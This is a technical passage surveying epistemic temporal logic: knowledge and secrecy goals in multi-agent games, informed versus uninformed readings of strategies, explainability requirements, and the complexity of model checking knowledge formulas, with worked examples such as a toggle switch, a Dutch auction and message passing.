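F (K_L p ∨ K_L ¬p)

If the two agents have winning strategies, they can use them to collude so that Low always finds out whether p is true. In this example, K_L ranges only over plays that follow the two agents' strategies, because colluders can agree in advance what a signal means.

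Computer security already had a related notion, nondeducibility on strategies, which Wittbold and Johnson introduced in 1990. A system fails their test if Low, the low-security user, can work out the secret on some play just by watching. In van der Meyden and Wilke's version, called strong deducibility on strategies, Low must work out the secret on every play but can also choose its own actions.

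The absence of winning strategies rules out a reliable leak, but it does not show that the system is secure, because the system may still leak the secret on some plays. Suppose High can switch on a light that Low sees, but a fault may keep the light off for ever. If High tries to switch it on only when p is true, Low learns that p is true on the plays where the light comes on. On the plays where it stays off, Low never learns whether p is true. If there is no other channel, no pair of strategies guarantees the goal. A test for occasional leaks needs an operator for "on some play", which LTLK does not have.

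### Knowledge goals are requirements on sets of plays

As in the patrol example, whether an agent knows something depends on which other plays are possible. A smaller example has two arenas with the same three positions, s, u and v. Every play starts in s, and a play that reaches u or v stays there. The proposition p is true only in u, and the agent observes only the passing of time.

| Arena | Moves from s | All plays | K p at moment 1 of s u u u … |
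|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to u or v | s u u u … and s v v v … | false |
| 2 | to u only | s u u u … | true |

The play s u u u … exists in both arenas, with the same labels and observations. The agent cannot rule out v in arena 1, but in arena 2 it has no other possibility to consider.

A programmer who replaces a free choice with a fixed one can therefore give away a secret without adding any new behaviour. If all plays of a system satisfy an LTL formula, they still do after some of the system's options are removed, since the remaining plays have not changed. Secrecy goals lack this property. For example, G ¬K p is true on both plays of arena 1, but removing the move to v makes it false on the play that remains.

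Requirements that concern a whole set of executions, and not each execution separately, are called hyperproperties. As Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, recount, Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008. A typical example is that any two executions with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, so that the outputs cannot depend on a secret input. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses such requirements by naming executions and comparing them. In this style, "on some execution, agent a knows ψ" becomes

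∃π₁ ∀π₂ (π₁ ≡_a π₂ → ψ(π₂))

There is an execution π₁ such that ψ is true on every execution π₂ that looks the same to a. Statements about nested knowledge need more alternation between "some" and "every". To state that a knows that b does not know whether ψ is true, Beutner and Finkbeiner use the quantifier pattern ∃∀∃∃. For every execution that a considers possible, there must be two executions that b cannot tell apart from it, one where ψ is true and one where ψ is false.

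This translation is harder when K stands inside a temporal operator. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) contains a theorem that HyperCTL, a more expressive relative of HyperLTL, can express every formula of linear time and knowledge for agents with perfect recall and a clock. But Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, proved that under the standard semantics each kind of logic can express properties the other cannot. Their example is X F K_a ¬p for an agent that sees only the clock, which means that p is false on all plays at the same moment, sometime after the start. In HyperLTL, the quantifiers over executions come before the temporal operators, so ∀π F ¬p allows a different moment for each execution. Knowledge logics cannot impose one temporal pattern on several executions at once. Bozzelli and colleagues also note that a translation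 exists under an extended semantics, and they define a logic with past operators that covers both kinds.

Common knowledge is harder to express than one agent's knowledge. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that one agent's knowledge of a fact can be tested by looking for a single execution that the agent cannot tell from the actual one and on which the fact is false. Common knowledge involves chains of executions of any length, in which one agent cannot tell the first from the second, another agent cannot tell the second from the third, and so on, so expressing it requires quantifying over sets of executions.

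### Explainability as a knowledge goal

Two papers from 2025 use knowledge operators to state when a system is explainable. Finkbeiner and Siber treat explainability as a flow of information that a system should provide, whereas secrecy requires a system to prevent one. In their example, an applicant chooses a job and a gender to apply with, a recruiter independently chooses a preferred combination, and the applicant gets an offer if the two match. Explainability requires that whenever there is no offer, there is some combination of attributes that the applicant knows could have led to one.

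Finkbeiner and Siber compare two versions of the system that differ only in whether the applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards. Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wanted a woman in sales. If she sees the preference, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If she doesn't, she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted an accountant. The sequence of events is the same in both versions, and she cannot force an offer in either. Even without seeing the preference, she knows that some combination would have worked, so that version satisfies a weaker requirement with "some combination" inside the K operator. They also prove that an algorithm can check such requirements on any finite system.

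In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) built a prototype checker and tested it on a Dutch auction, where the price falls at each step and the first bidder wins. If several bid first at the same time, chance decides the winner. The main requirement is that whenever the auction closes without bidder 1 winning, bidder 1 knows which of its own actions, or failures to act, caused the loss. They define the cause by the smallest changes to those actions that could have led to a different result.

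Suppose bidder 2 bids at step 2 and bidder 1 bids at step 3. Bidder 1 loses because it does not bid at step 1 or step 2. If it sees only its own bids and the auctioneer, it does not know this cause, because it cannot rule out that bidder 2 bid at step 1, in which case a bid at step 2 would have been too late.

The checker also tested the secrecy goal G ¬K_1 bid_2 and two other kinds of explanation, one covering the other agents' actions and the other covering all agents' actions. The tests used auctions with two to five bidders.

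| What bidder 1 sees besides its own bids, its own result and the auctioneer | Knows the cause among its own actions | Knows the cause among others' actions | Knows the cause among all actions | Secrecy of bidder 2's bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no | yes |
| all bids | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a signal when the first bid arrives | yes | no | no | only with three or more bidders |

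From the signal, bidder 1 learns how early it would have had to bid, but not who was faster. With only two bidders, a bidder can work this out anyway, because if it hears the signal without having bid, it knows that the other one did. The longest check took 10.4 seconds.

The secrecy goal in these tests is one-sided. While the auction is open and nobody has bid yet, bidder 1 can infer from the absence of a signal that bidder 2 is not bidding. The version with the signal therefore fails two-sided secrecy for any number of bidders.

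Finkbeiner and colleagues found a similar trade-off in rock paper scissors when each player sees only its own move and the result. A player who loses knows what the opponent played, so the loss is explainable but the opponent's move is not secret. Some people add a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The opponent's choice of rock then stays secret except after a draw, but a player who loses with rock cannot tell whether the opponent played paper or the well, and so does not know whether scissors or paper would have won.

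K describes ideal reasoners, so these results show that the bidder or the applicant gets the information, but not that a person would draw the right conclusion from it.

### Could extra propositions replace the operator?

A modeller could avoid K by adding a basic fact such as knows_1_safe_C to the arena and writing the goal in LTL, but would then have to make sure that the fact is true exactly when the drone has the information.

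Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden describe a way of doing this by hand for programs that contain knowledge conditions. The user replaces each condition K_i ψ with an ordinary variable and guesses a rule for setting it. A model checker then tests whether the variable always agrees with K_i ψ. If it doesn't, the user studies the counterexample, corrects the rule and tries again. This method removes K from the goal and the finished program, but the test still needs it. Their earlier attempts to check one such program, based on repeated rounds of the dining cryptographers protocol, nearly reached the limits of their model checker even with few agents.

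Van der Meyden and Wilke show that extra propositions can replace K in goals that require knowledge but never ignorance. Each agent's strategy also specifies which facts the agent claims to know, and the new goal requires every claim to be true. Under a uniform strategy, an agent makes the same claims after all histories that look the same to it, so if its claims are never false, it knows what it claims. The method fails for secrecy, because b could know p and still satisfy "b never claims to know p".

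A modeller can also handle secrecy by building the agent's information set into each position of the arena, but this can make the arena very large. An arena with n positions has up to 2^n − 1 information sets. In the small patrol, drone 1 has 18 views, each compatible with twelve positions, which allows up to 18 × 4,095 = 73,710 information sets. A proposition for K_1 K_2 safe_C would also require recording which information sets drone 2 might have, which can make the arena exponentially larger again.

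Even this construction assumes that what an agent can infer from an observation depends only on the arena. When High and Low agree on a signal, what Low learns from the light depends on High's strategy, so the modeller cannot work out the information sets before the strategies are fixed.

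## Do the agents know which strategies are being played?

In the High and Low example, K_L ranges only over plays that follow the two agents' strategies, but the truth clause for K_a ranges over every play of the arena. In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, Maubert and Murano call the first reading informed and the second uninformed.

A single definition covers both. Bozianu and colleagues evaluate formulas relative to a set of plays R, and their clause for knowledge is

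R, π, i ⊨ K_a φ when R, π′, i ⊨ φ for every play π′ in R with π′_≤i ≈_a π_≤i

Let σ stand for the team's strategies and Out(σ) for their outcomes. R is the set of all plays of the arena under the uninformed reading and Out(σ) under the informed reading. Under both readings, σ wins if φ is true at moment 0 of every play in Out(σ).

### Who uses which reading

The informed reading comes from research on synthesis. In a paper that first appeared in 1998, van der Meyden and Vardi evaluate K only over the runs in which every agent follows its protocol. Van der Meyden and Wilke do the same, and note that their semantics implicitly assumes the protocol is common knowledge. Maubert and Murano observe that this assumption is easy to miss. The formulas are ordinary LTLK and do not mention strategies, and the restriction to these runs appears only in the definition of a correct protocol.

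Bernd Puchala pointed out the assumption in 2010 and studied the same synthesis problem under the uninformed reading. Maubert and Murano adopted this reading in 2018, and Maubert and colleagues also used it in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020). The uninformed reading is also usual in logics whose formulas refer directly to strategies.

Both readings can appear in one paper. When Bozianu and colleagues describe synthesis as a game, they evaluate the goal over all executions of the environment, but their formal definition evaluates it only over those that the strategy allows. The difference matters in the toggle switch example, where their winning strategy works only under the formal definition.

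### A fixed set of winning plays, or one that depends on the strategy

Under the uninformed reading, a formula φ defines the set Win_φ before anyone chooses a strategy. The team then looks for strategies whose outcomes all lie in that set, as in any other game. Under the informed reading, the same play can count as a success with one strategy and a failure with another.

The toggle switch, with its goal G(K on ∨ K ¬on), gives an example. On the play s1 s3 s3 s3 …, the switch starts on and is off from moment 1. This play can occur with either of two strategies:

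- The agent toggles once and then does nothing. The switch is then off from moment 1 on every outcome, so the agent knows that it is off, and the goal is true on this play.
- The agent never toggles, and the timer turns the switch off at the first step. The strategy also allows the play s1 s2 s2 s2 …, on which the switch stays on and the light fails. The two plays look the same, so at moment 1 the agent does not know whether the switch is on, and the goal is false.

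In *Synthesis of Winning Strategies for Interaction under Partial Information*, Puchala (2013) gives the two computational problems different names. The strategy problem is to find strategies whose outcomes lie in a fixed set. The realizability problem is to find strategies that make the formula true when K ranges only over those strategies' outcomes.

### The toggle switch under each reading

Play starts in s1 or s2, with the switch on. Under the informed reading, the strategy "toggle once, then do nothing" wins. Its only outcomes are s1 s3 s3 … and s2 s3 s3 …, and in both the switch is off from moment 1 onward. The agent therefore always knows whether the switch is on, without needing the light.

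Van der Meyden and Vardi use a different winning strategy, which toggles the switch at every step. The agent can then tell the switch's state by counting observations, since the switch is on after an odd number of them and off after an even number.

A strategy wins under the informed reading exactly when it toggles every time the switch is on. Suppose a strategy does this, and the agent knows the state of the switch at some moment. If the switch is on, the agent toggles and knows that it will be off next. If the switch is off, the agent also knows the next state, because the switch stays off unless the agent toggles, and the agent knows which action its strategy prescribes. Since the agent knows the state at moment 0, it knows it at every moment. Suppose instead that the strategy does nothing at some point where the switch is on. The next position may be s2 or s3, and the light is dark in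 both, so the agent does not know whether the switch is on.

Under the uninformed reading, no strategy wins in the switch example, as shown earlier. After the agent toggles in s1, the light is dark, but K also ranges over the possibility that the agent did nothing and the light failed.

This result depends on the choice not to record the agent's actions in the positions. If each position also contained the agent's last action, and the agent could see it, a history in which the agent toggled would no longer look like one in which it did nothing. Toggling in s1 or s2 always leads to s3, so after toggling the agent would know that the switch is off. Then "toggle once, then do nothing" would win again, as would every other strategy that wins under the informed reading.

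The table compares the three cases at moment 1, after the agent has toggled in s1.

| Reading | Plays that look the same so far | Possible positions | K ¬on |
|---|---|---|---|
| informed | s1 s3 s3 s3 … | s3 | true |
| uninformed, actions not recorded | all plays that begin s1 s2 or s1 s3 | s2, s3 | false |
| uninformed, actions recorded and visible | all plays that begin with s1, a toggle and s3 | s3 | true |

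### Knowing one's own plan

From recorded actions the agent can learn what it has done, but not what it is going to do. The formula K G ¬on means that the agent knows the switch will stay off for ever. With "toggle once, then do nothing", this formula is true at moment 1 under the informed reading, because the switch stays off on every outcome. Under the uninformed reading it is false, even if the arena records the agent's actions, because a play on which the agent toggles again at the next step looks the same up to moment 1. For the same reason the agent does not even know X ¬on.

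The goal F K G ¬on therefore has a winning strategy under the informed reading. It has none under the uninformed reading, even for an agent that sees every position in full, because at any moment of any play the switch is either on already or can be turned on with one toggle.

Under the uninformed reading, K G ¬on means that the agent knows the switch cannot come on again, whatever the agent itself does. For the agent to be able to gain this knowledge, the modeller has to build the commitment into the arena, for instance as an action that locks the switch in the off position. Once the agent has seen itself lock a switch that it knows is off, K G ¬on is true under both readings.

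Suppose there is only one agent, it sees its own actions, and it follows a uniform strategy σ. Then every history that it cannot tell apart from the actual one also follows σ, so the informed reading excludes none of them. To see why, let h be a history in which the agent has followed σ, and let h′ be any other history of the arena that looks the same to it. At each step, the agent has observed the same things in both histories, so σ prescribes the same action in both. The agent took that action in h. Since it sees its own actions and the histories look the same, it also took that action in h′. Therefore h′ follows σ.

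A single agent therefore knows the same things about the present under both readings. But K_a ranges over whole plays, so it also covers how those histories can continue. As Maubert and Murano explain, the uninformed reading includes every continuation that the arena allows, while the informed reading includes only those that follow the strategies. The same strategies win under both readings if the agent sees its own actions and no temporal operator appears inside K_a, but the winning strategies can differ if K_a is applied to a formula about the future.

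Puchala uses the argument about histories to conclude that, for one player against an environment, the strategy problem and the realizability problem coincide if the player can distinguish its own actions. This does not always hold for goals in which K applies to a statement about the future, and F K G ¬on is a counterexample.

### Why teammates widen the gap

An agent can act on a teammate's plan without knowing, in the uninformed sense, that the teammate has carried it out. In a two-player example from Puchala, player 2, who sees everything, moves left or right. Player 1 then chooses an action without seeing this move. If player 2 went left, the action a reaches the goal, so the players can agree that player 2 goes left and player 1 chooses a. This plan wins under both readings, because the goal of reaching a position contains no K.

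Under the informed reading, player 1 knows before it acts that it is on the left, because no outcome goes right. Under the uninformed reading it does not know this, and a record of its own actions would not help, because player 2 made the move. If the goal also required player 1 to know where it is, the team could win only under the informed reading. Puchala describes this as the difference between relying on a strategy and knowing that someone is playing it.

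Puchala makes a similar distinction for histories that already settle the result. If the team wins on every continuation of a history, or loses on every one, a player can ignore that history when choosing an action, because no choice there changes the result. But the history may still be the actual one, so Puchala does not want to say the player knows it has not happened.

In the left-or-right example, it would be enough for player 1 to see player 2's action, but seeing a teammate's actions is not enough in general. In another of Puchala's examples, the environment first moves to one of two positions, and only player 2 sees which. Player 2 then plays a in one position and b in the other, and player 1 sees the action. Under the informed reading, player 1 can infer the position from the action. Under the uninformed reading, player 1 cannot, because player 2 could have played a in either position.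 High's signal to Low has the same problem, because if Low sees the signal without knowing the code, Low learns only that the signal occurred.

The argument for a single agent fails here because it relied on the strategy prescribing the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent. Player 2's strategy has this property only for histories that look the same to player 2. If two histories look the same to player 1 but different to player 2, player 2's strategy can prescribe a after the first and b after the second. If player 2 plays a after both, only the first continuation follows the strategy. The informed reading therefore excludes the second, even though player 1 cannot rule it out from observations alone.

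The argument still works for a teammate who sees no more than player 1 does, if player 1 also sees the teammate's actions, because any two histories that look the same to player 1 then look the same to the teammate. So the gap in what agents know about the present comes from teammates who have information the agent lacks, or whose actions it can't see. For teams whose members can be ordered by how much they see, synthesis is decidable under the uninformed reading but undecidable under the informed one.

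### When knowing the strategies makes a goal harder

Under the informed reading, K_a ranges over fewer plays, because the outcomes of the team's strategies are only some of the plays of the arena. Agents therefore know at least as much about the current position, such as whether the switch is on, as they do under the uninformed reading. So if K never stands under a negation in the goal, any strategies that win under the uninformed reading also win under the informed one. The toggle switch example shows that the converse fails.

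Secrecy goals, by contrast, are harder to achieve under the informed reading, because it applies to opponents as well. If the team is hiding something from an opponent b, K_b still ranges only over the outcomes of the team's strategies, which amounts to assuming that b knows those strategies.

Take again the small arena whose plays move from s to u or v, with p true only in u. Suppose that the team chooses the move and that b observes only the passing of time. The team wants b not to know at moment 1 whether p is true:

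X (¬K_b p ∧ ¬K_b ¬p)

Under the uninformed reading, every strategy wins, because b cannot rule out either move. Under the informed reading, no strategy that picks a single move wins, because b knows that p is true if the strategy is to go to u, and that p is false if it is to go to v.

A strategy that leaves the choice open avoids this. In the 2013 version of their paper, van der Meyden and Vardi let a protocol assign a set of permitted actions to each sequence of observations, instead of a single action. A protocol that permits both moves has both plays as outcomes, so b does not know whether p is true, even though b knows the protocol. Leaving a choice open never helps with an LTL goal.

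For goals in which K occurs only under negation, strategies that win under the informed reading also win under the uninformed one. The informed reading, like perfect recall, is therefore the cautious choice for secrecy. Strategies that win under the informed reading keep the secret even if the opponent finds out how the team's programs work.

### Which reading fits which situation

Maubert and Murano consider both readings realistic. Players who cooperate and can communicate may tell each other their strategies, as High and Low do, and the informed reading then describes what they can work out. But in many distributed systems each component receives only its own program. If K were interpreted using the other programs too, a component would count as knowing things it cannot work out.

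In the dining cryptographers protocol, participants can learn from the announcements only if they know that the others are following the protocol. Suppose the arena lets each cryptographer announce "same" or "different" freely, and the protocol is a strategy for choosing the announcement. Under the informed reading, a cryptographer who did not pay can count the "different" announcements and learn whether one of the others paid. She cannot learn this under the uninformed reading, because any announcement is compatible with any payer. A modeller who uses the uninformed reading therefore has to build the protocol's rules into the arena, so that the only announcements available are those the protocol prescribes.

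Maubert and Murano describe a case in which an agent can be said not to know its own strategy. The agent carries out the strategy step by step, without access to what the strategy would have prescribed in other circumstances, so it cannot check whether a history that it considers possible follows the strategy. Puchala likewise notes that a controller in a reactive system only sends and receives signals, and cannot really be said to realise what it is doing. Puchala treats whether to assume that agents know the strategies as a design decision that depends on the situation.

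Many situations lie between the two readings, because an agent often knows its own strategy but not those of its teammates. Maubert and Murano describe how to model this by storing the last joint move in each position and letting each agent see its own part. This gives agents the right knowledge about the present, but not about their own future actions. An agent that saw at least as much as a teammate before this change still does only if it can also see the teammate's actions.

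### Winning from the actual start, or from every possible start

Agents may also be unsure where the play began. A team wins objectively if its strategies succeed from the actual starting position, and subjectively if they succeed from every starting position that at least one member considers possible. Maubert and colleagues, in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals*, express both notions through the choice of V_I, the set of initial positions. V_I contains only the actual start for objective winning, and all the starts that some team member cannot tell apart from the actual one for subjective winning.

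This encoding relies on the definition of K_a, which ranges over plays that start anywhere in the arena, so V_I determines only where the outcomes begin. If K_a ranged only over plays that start in V_I, every agent would know where the play started once V_I was reduced to one position.

In the toggle switch example, suppose the play actually starts in s2, where the switch is on and the light is dark. The agent cannot rule out s3, where the switch is off. The goal is X ¬on, so the switch must be off at the next moment.

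| Action at moment 0 | From s2 | From s3 |
|---|---|---|
| toggle | the switch goes off, so the goal is met | the switch goes on, so the goal fails |
| do nothing | the switch may stay on, so the goal may fail | the switch stays off, so the goal is met |

With V_I = {s2}, the agent wins by toggling, but with V_I = {s2, s3}, no strategy wins, because the agent must take the same action in both positions and neither action works in both. So an agent can have an objectively winning strategy without being able to tell that the strategy will win. A designer who knows the starting position and programs the agent can rely on a strategy that wins objectively, but an agent that must choose its own strategy and wants to be sure it works needs one that wins subjectively.

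Even under objective winning, the agent is uncertain about the initial state. The goal G(K on ∨ K ¬on) fails at moment 0 when V_I = {s2}, because the agent still considers s3 possible. In van der Meyden and Vardi's framework, by contrast, the initial states determine both where runs begin and what the agents consider possible. If s2 is the only initial state, their agent knows that the switch is on and wins by toggling. A winning protocol in their framework succeeds from every initial state, including every one that an agent considers possible, so it always wins subjectively.

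Team members may consider different starting positions possible. At the start of the small patrol, with drone 1 over A and drone 2 over B, each drone considers twelve positions possible. Two of these are the same for both drones, the actual position and the one that differs from it only in that C is unsafe. For subjective winning, V_I therefore contains 12 + 12 − 2 = 22 positions instead of one.

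If the team wins from all 22 positions, each drone that knows the strategies can conclude that they will succeed. But it may not be able to conclude that the other drone knows this too. For example, drone 1 considers it possible that drone 2 started over zone C and that C is unsafe. In that case, drone 2 would consider it possible that drone 1 is over B and that A is unsafe, which is not one of the 22 positions. The team has common knowledge that the strategies will succeed only if they win from every position that such a chain of possibilities can reach.

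## How hard is it to check a knowledge formula on a given system?

In model checking, the agents' programs are already part of the system, so there is no strategy to find, and K_a ranges over the plays of that system. An algorithm can follow a play one position at a time for an LTL formula, but for an LTLK formula it must also keep track of what the agents consider possible, and storing this information accounts for most of the complexity.

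### Updating an information set

In *Dynamics of Common Knowledge*, van der Meyden describes a sender that can send one message to a receiver. The channel delivers it either immediately or one step later. The system starts in state w and may stay there forever.

| Position | Situation | Sender sees | Receiver sees | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | not yet sent | not sent | nothing | w, t, d |
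| t | in transit | sent | nothing | d |
| d | arrived | sent | received | d |

After a history h, agent a's information set contains the last position of every history that looks the same to a as h. An algorithm does not need to store those histories, because the next information set depends only on the current one and the new observation. If the current set is I and the play moves to position s, the new set is

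Up_a(I, s) = R(I) ∩ [s]_a

Here R(I) contains every position that can follow a position in I, and [s]_a contains every position that looks like s to a. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano state the rule in this form in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024). The table shows three updates for each agent on a play that begins w, w, t, d.

| Moment | Position | R(I) for the receiver | Receiver's set | R(I) for the sender | Sender's set |
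|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w | – | {w} | – | {w} |
| 1 | w | {w, t, d} | {w, t} | {w, t, d} | {w} |
| 2 | t | {w, t, d} | {w, t} | {w, t, d} | {t, d} |
| 3 | d | {w, t, d} | {d} | {d} | {d} |

At moment 3 both agents know that the message has arrived. The receiver sees the message. The sender sees the same as at moment 2, but it remembers having sent the message by moment 2, and the channel never takes more than one extra step.

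Let p mean "the message has arrived". K_a p is true exactly when p is true at every position in agent a's information set, and K_a F p is true when F p holds on every continuation from each of those positions. If only one agent's knowledge matters, the algorithm can therefore apply LTL methods to a larger system, where each position is a pair of an original position and an information set, and treat K_a p as an ordinary label.

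### Knowledge about knowledge

These pairs are not enough to check K_r K_s p, "the receiver knows that the sender knows that the message has arrived". The histories w d d and w t d both end in d, and each agent's information set is {d} after both, but the formula is true after one and false after the other.

| Actual history | Histories that look the same to the receiver | Sender's information set after each | K_r K_s p |
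|---|---|---|---|
| w d d | w d d | {d} | true |
| w t d | w t d | {d} | false |
| | w w d | {t, d} | |

After w t d, the receiver cannot rule out that the sender only just sent the message and does not yet know whether it has arrived. To evaluate the formula, an algorithm has to store each position the receiver considers possible, together with the sender's information set there. For w d d this gives {(d, {d})}, and for w t d it gives {(d, {d}), (d, {t, d})}.

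Each further level of nesting needs another layer of sets. Van der Meyden and Shilov, who settled in 1999 whether this kind of model checking is decidable, stored the layers in structures called k-trees:

- A 0-tree is a position.
- A (k + 1)-tree is a position together with one set of k-trees for each agent. Agent a's set contains the k-tree of every history that a considers possible.

A 1-tree is a position together with every player's information set. The algorithm updates k-trees by the same rule as information sets. When the play moves to s, it takes each tree in player a's set and extends it by every move to a position that looks like s to a, updating the sets inside that tree in the same way. The new k-tree depends only on the old one and s. Since there are finitely many k-trees, they form a finite system on which an algorithm can evaluate any formula whose K operators are nested at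 most k deep, so model checking for LTLK is decidable.

The number of trees grows very fast. Let N_k be the number of possible k-trees for n positions and m agents. Each agent's set can be any set of k-trees, so

N_0 = n and N_(k+1) = n · 2^(m · N_k)

With three positions and two agents, there are 3 possible 0-trees, 192 1-trees and 3 · 2^384 2-trees, a number with 117 digits. Each level of nesting moves the previous number into an exponent. Van der Meyden and Shilov's algorithm therefore uses memory polynomial in a tower of exponentials whose height is the nesting depth and whose top exponent is proportional to the size of the system, according to *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden.

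Many of these trees never occur. In the message system, only five of the 192 possible 1-trees do. But van der Meyden and Shilov also proved a nonelementary lower bound for two or more agents, so no algorithm can avoid the tower on every input. *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (Shilov and Garanina, 2002) shows where the difficulty comes from in a related branching-time logic. The proof starts from a logic about numbers and finite sets of numbers that was already known to be nonelementary. A history encodes a value for each variable, and each variable has its own agent, who sees everything except that variable's value. "For every value of x" then becomes "agent x knows that", so nested quantifiers become nested knowledge operators. The proof then simulates all these agents with two.

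### Counting alternations between agents

The exact complexity at each level remained open for twenty years, until Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano determined it in *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2019), a paper they later extended into the 2024 one. They measure a formula by its alternation depth, which increases only when a knowledge operator for one agent is nested inside an operator for another. K_b K_a p therefore has depth 2, while K_a ¬K_a p has depth 1, because a's information set already determines what a knows about its own knowledge.

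Checking formulas of alternation depth at most k, with k at least 1, is (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete. The memory needed is bounded by a tower of k − 1 exponentials, one fewer than in the earlier bound for LTLK.

| Formula | Alternation depth | Complexity of checking formulas up to this depth |
|---|---|---|
| G ⋀_z ⋁_a (K_a safe_z ∨ K_a ¬safe_z) | 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| F K_a K_b p | 2 | EXPSPACE-complete |
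| F K_a K_b K_a p | 3 | 2-EXPSPACE-complete |

The patrol goal mentions several drones, but it is in the lowest class because it doesn't involve what one drone knows about another's knowledge. Secrecy goals and the goal of the dining cryptographers are in the lowest class for the same reason.

At depth 1, the algorithm guesses a play step by step and stores only the current position, the current information sets and the subformulas that should be true, so it never builds the whole larger system. If some play violates the formula, then one such play repeats itself after at most exponentially many steps, and a counter for that many steps needs only polynomial memory. The small patrol has up to 216 · 2^432 combinations of a position and two information sets, but the algorithm can store one in 440 bits.

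When the alternation depth is greater than 1, the algorithm first builds the larger system in full, evaluates the innermost knowledge formulas there, and replaces them with labels. This lowers the depth by one but makes the system exponentially larger. The algorithm repeats this step until the depth is 1.

LTL model checking is also PSPACE-complete, but for a fixed formula it takes time linear in the size of the system. Engelhardt and colleagues proved that with knowledge operators, the problem is already PSPACE-hard for one fixed formula about a single agent with perfect recall. The lower bounds of Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano likewise need only two agents and one fixed formula at each depth. A short formula therefore does not make the problem easy when the system is large.

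### Common and distributed knowledge

Common knowledge has no fixed nesting depth. Whether φ is common knowledge in a group G, written C_G φ, depends on arbitrarily long chains of indistinguishable histories.

In the message system, the agents never reach common knowledge that the message has arrived. Suppose that the sender sends it at the first opportunity and it arrives at once. At moment 3 there is still the chain

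wddd ≈_s wtdd ≈_r wwdd ≈_s wwtd ≈_r wwwd ≈_s wwwt ≈_r wwww

and in the last history the message has not even been sent. At this moment K_r K_s K_r K_s p is true, but adding another K_r K_s in front makes it false. Van der Meyden shows that waiting one more step always adds one more level K_r K_s, without ever producing common knowledge. If the channel always delivered at once, both agents would see the same thing and the arrival would be common knowledge immediately.

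Adding C_G to LTLK makes model checking undecidable for two or more agents with perfect recall, provided that formulas can use U. If X is the only temporal operator, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The reason for the difference can be seen in Shilov and Garanina's proof for branching time, which represents the tape of a Turing machine as a history with one position per cell. One agent cannot tell a tape from a record of the next step half carried out, and the other cannot tell that record from the tape after the step. A chain of histories in which one of the agents cannot tell each history from the next therefore represents a computation, and a formula with C_G can express that the machine never reaches its accepting state. If X is the only temporal operator, a formula can refer to only a fixed number of steps ahead, which limits the length of the tape. With U, a formula can cover tapes of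 every length, so a model-checking algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Engelhardt and colleagues identify an exception: systems in which agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone at once. Their examples include the card game bridge, where everybody hears each bid and sees each card played. For each possible starting position, their algorithm records which positions are compatible with the broadcasts so far. All agents share this record, and each adds only its own first and latest observations, so the algorithm doesn't need nested sets. Model checking is then in PSPACE, even with common knowledge.

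Distributed knowledge, what a group could work out by pooling its observations, is much easier to check. D_G φ is true if φ is true after every history that no member of G can tell from the actual one. Under synchronous perfect recall, an algorithm can add one agent that sees everything the members of G see, and replace D_G with that agent's K operator.

### Agents that remember less

The tower of exponentials comes from perfect recall. The table compares perfect recall with weaker assumptions, using the sender's information set at moment 3 of the play w w t d.

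| What the agent uses | Sender's set | LTLK | LTLK with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| current observation | {t, d} | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| current observation and a clock | {t, d} | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| last two observations, with a fixed number of agents | {d} | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| all observations and a clock | {d} | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete at alternation depth k | undecidable |

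An agent that uses only its current observation considers possible every reachable position that looks the same to it, so the algorithm needs no information sets. An agent with a clock can rule out some of these positions. At moment 0, for example, a receiver knows that the message is not in transit only if it has a clock. The algorithm then has to track which positions the system can be in after the number of steps taken so far, but this set is the same for every agent.

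For bounded recall, a modeller can store the remembered observations in the positions and then treat the agents as having no other memory. The number of positions grows exponentially with the number of observations remembered. In the message system, remembering two observations is enough, because a sender that has seen "sent" twice in a row knows that the message has arrived.

Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano show that the complexity of checking a formula drops to PSPACE, with or without common knowledge, if agents with synchronous perfect recall never learn to distinguish plays that looked the same at first.

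Engelhardt and colleagues consider perfect recall the most appropriate assumption for analysing security and for designing protocols that make the best use of information, while the weaker assumptions are closer to how systems are built.

### Checking consensus protocols with MCK

Programs that can check knowledge formulas include MCMAS, which supports agents without memory, and MCK, which also supports clocks and perfect recall. *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, by Huang and van der Meyden, gives algorithms that represent large sets of positions as decision diagrams, which are often far more compact than lists.

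*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) uses MCK to check whether protocols for Byzantine Agreement decide as early as they could. In this problem, each computer prefers some value, and the computers must agree on one of the preferred values even though some of them may be faulty. In the simultaneous version, all nonfaulty computers must decide in the same round. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the best rule is to decide on a value as soon as the nonfaulty computers have common knowledge that at least one computer preferred it.

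A computer may not know whether it is faulty itself. The rule therefore uses a weaker notion than knowledge, in which computer i believes φ if

K_i (i is nonfaulty → φ)

Common belief replaces common knowledge in the same way. K_i compares only the variables that the protocol requires computer i to store, so the agents have bounded memory and the undecidability result does not apply.

The study covered protocols for the simultaneous version and for one in which computers may decide at different times. One was Lynch's FloodSet, where computers keep passing on the values they have seen. In two others, each computer also counts how many others it heard from in the latest round, and in one of these it remembers the previous count too. A computer could fail by crashing partway through sending its messages and then staying silent, or by continuing to run but failing to send some of them.

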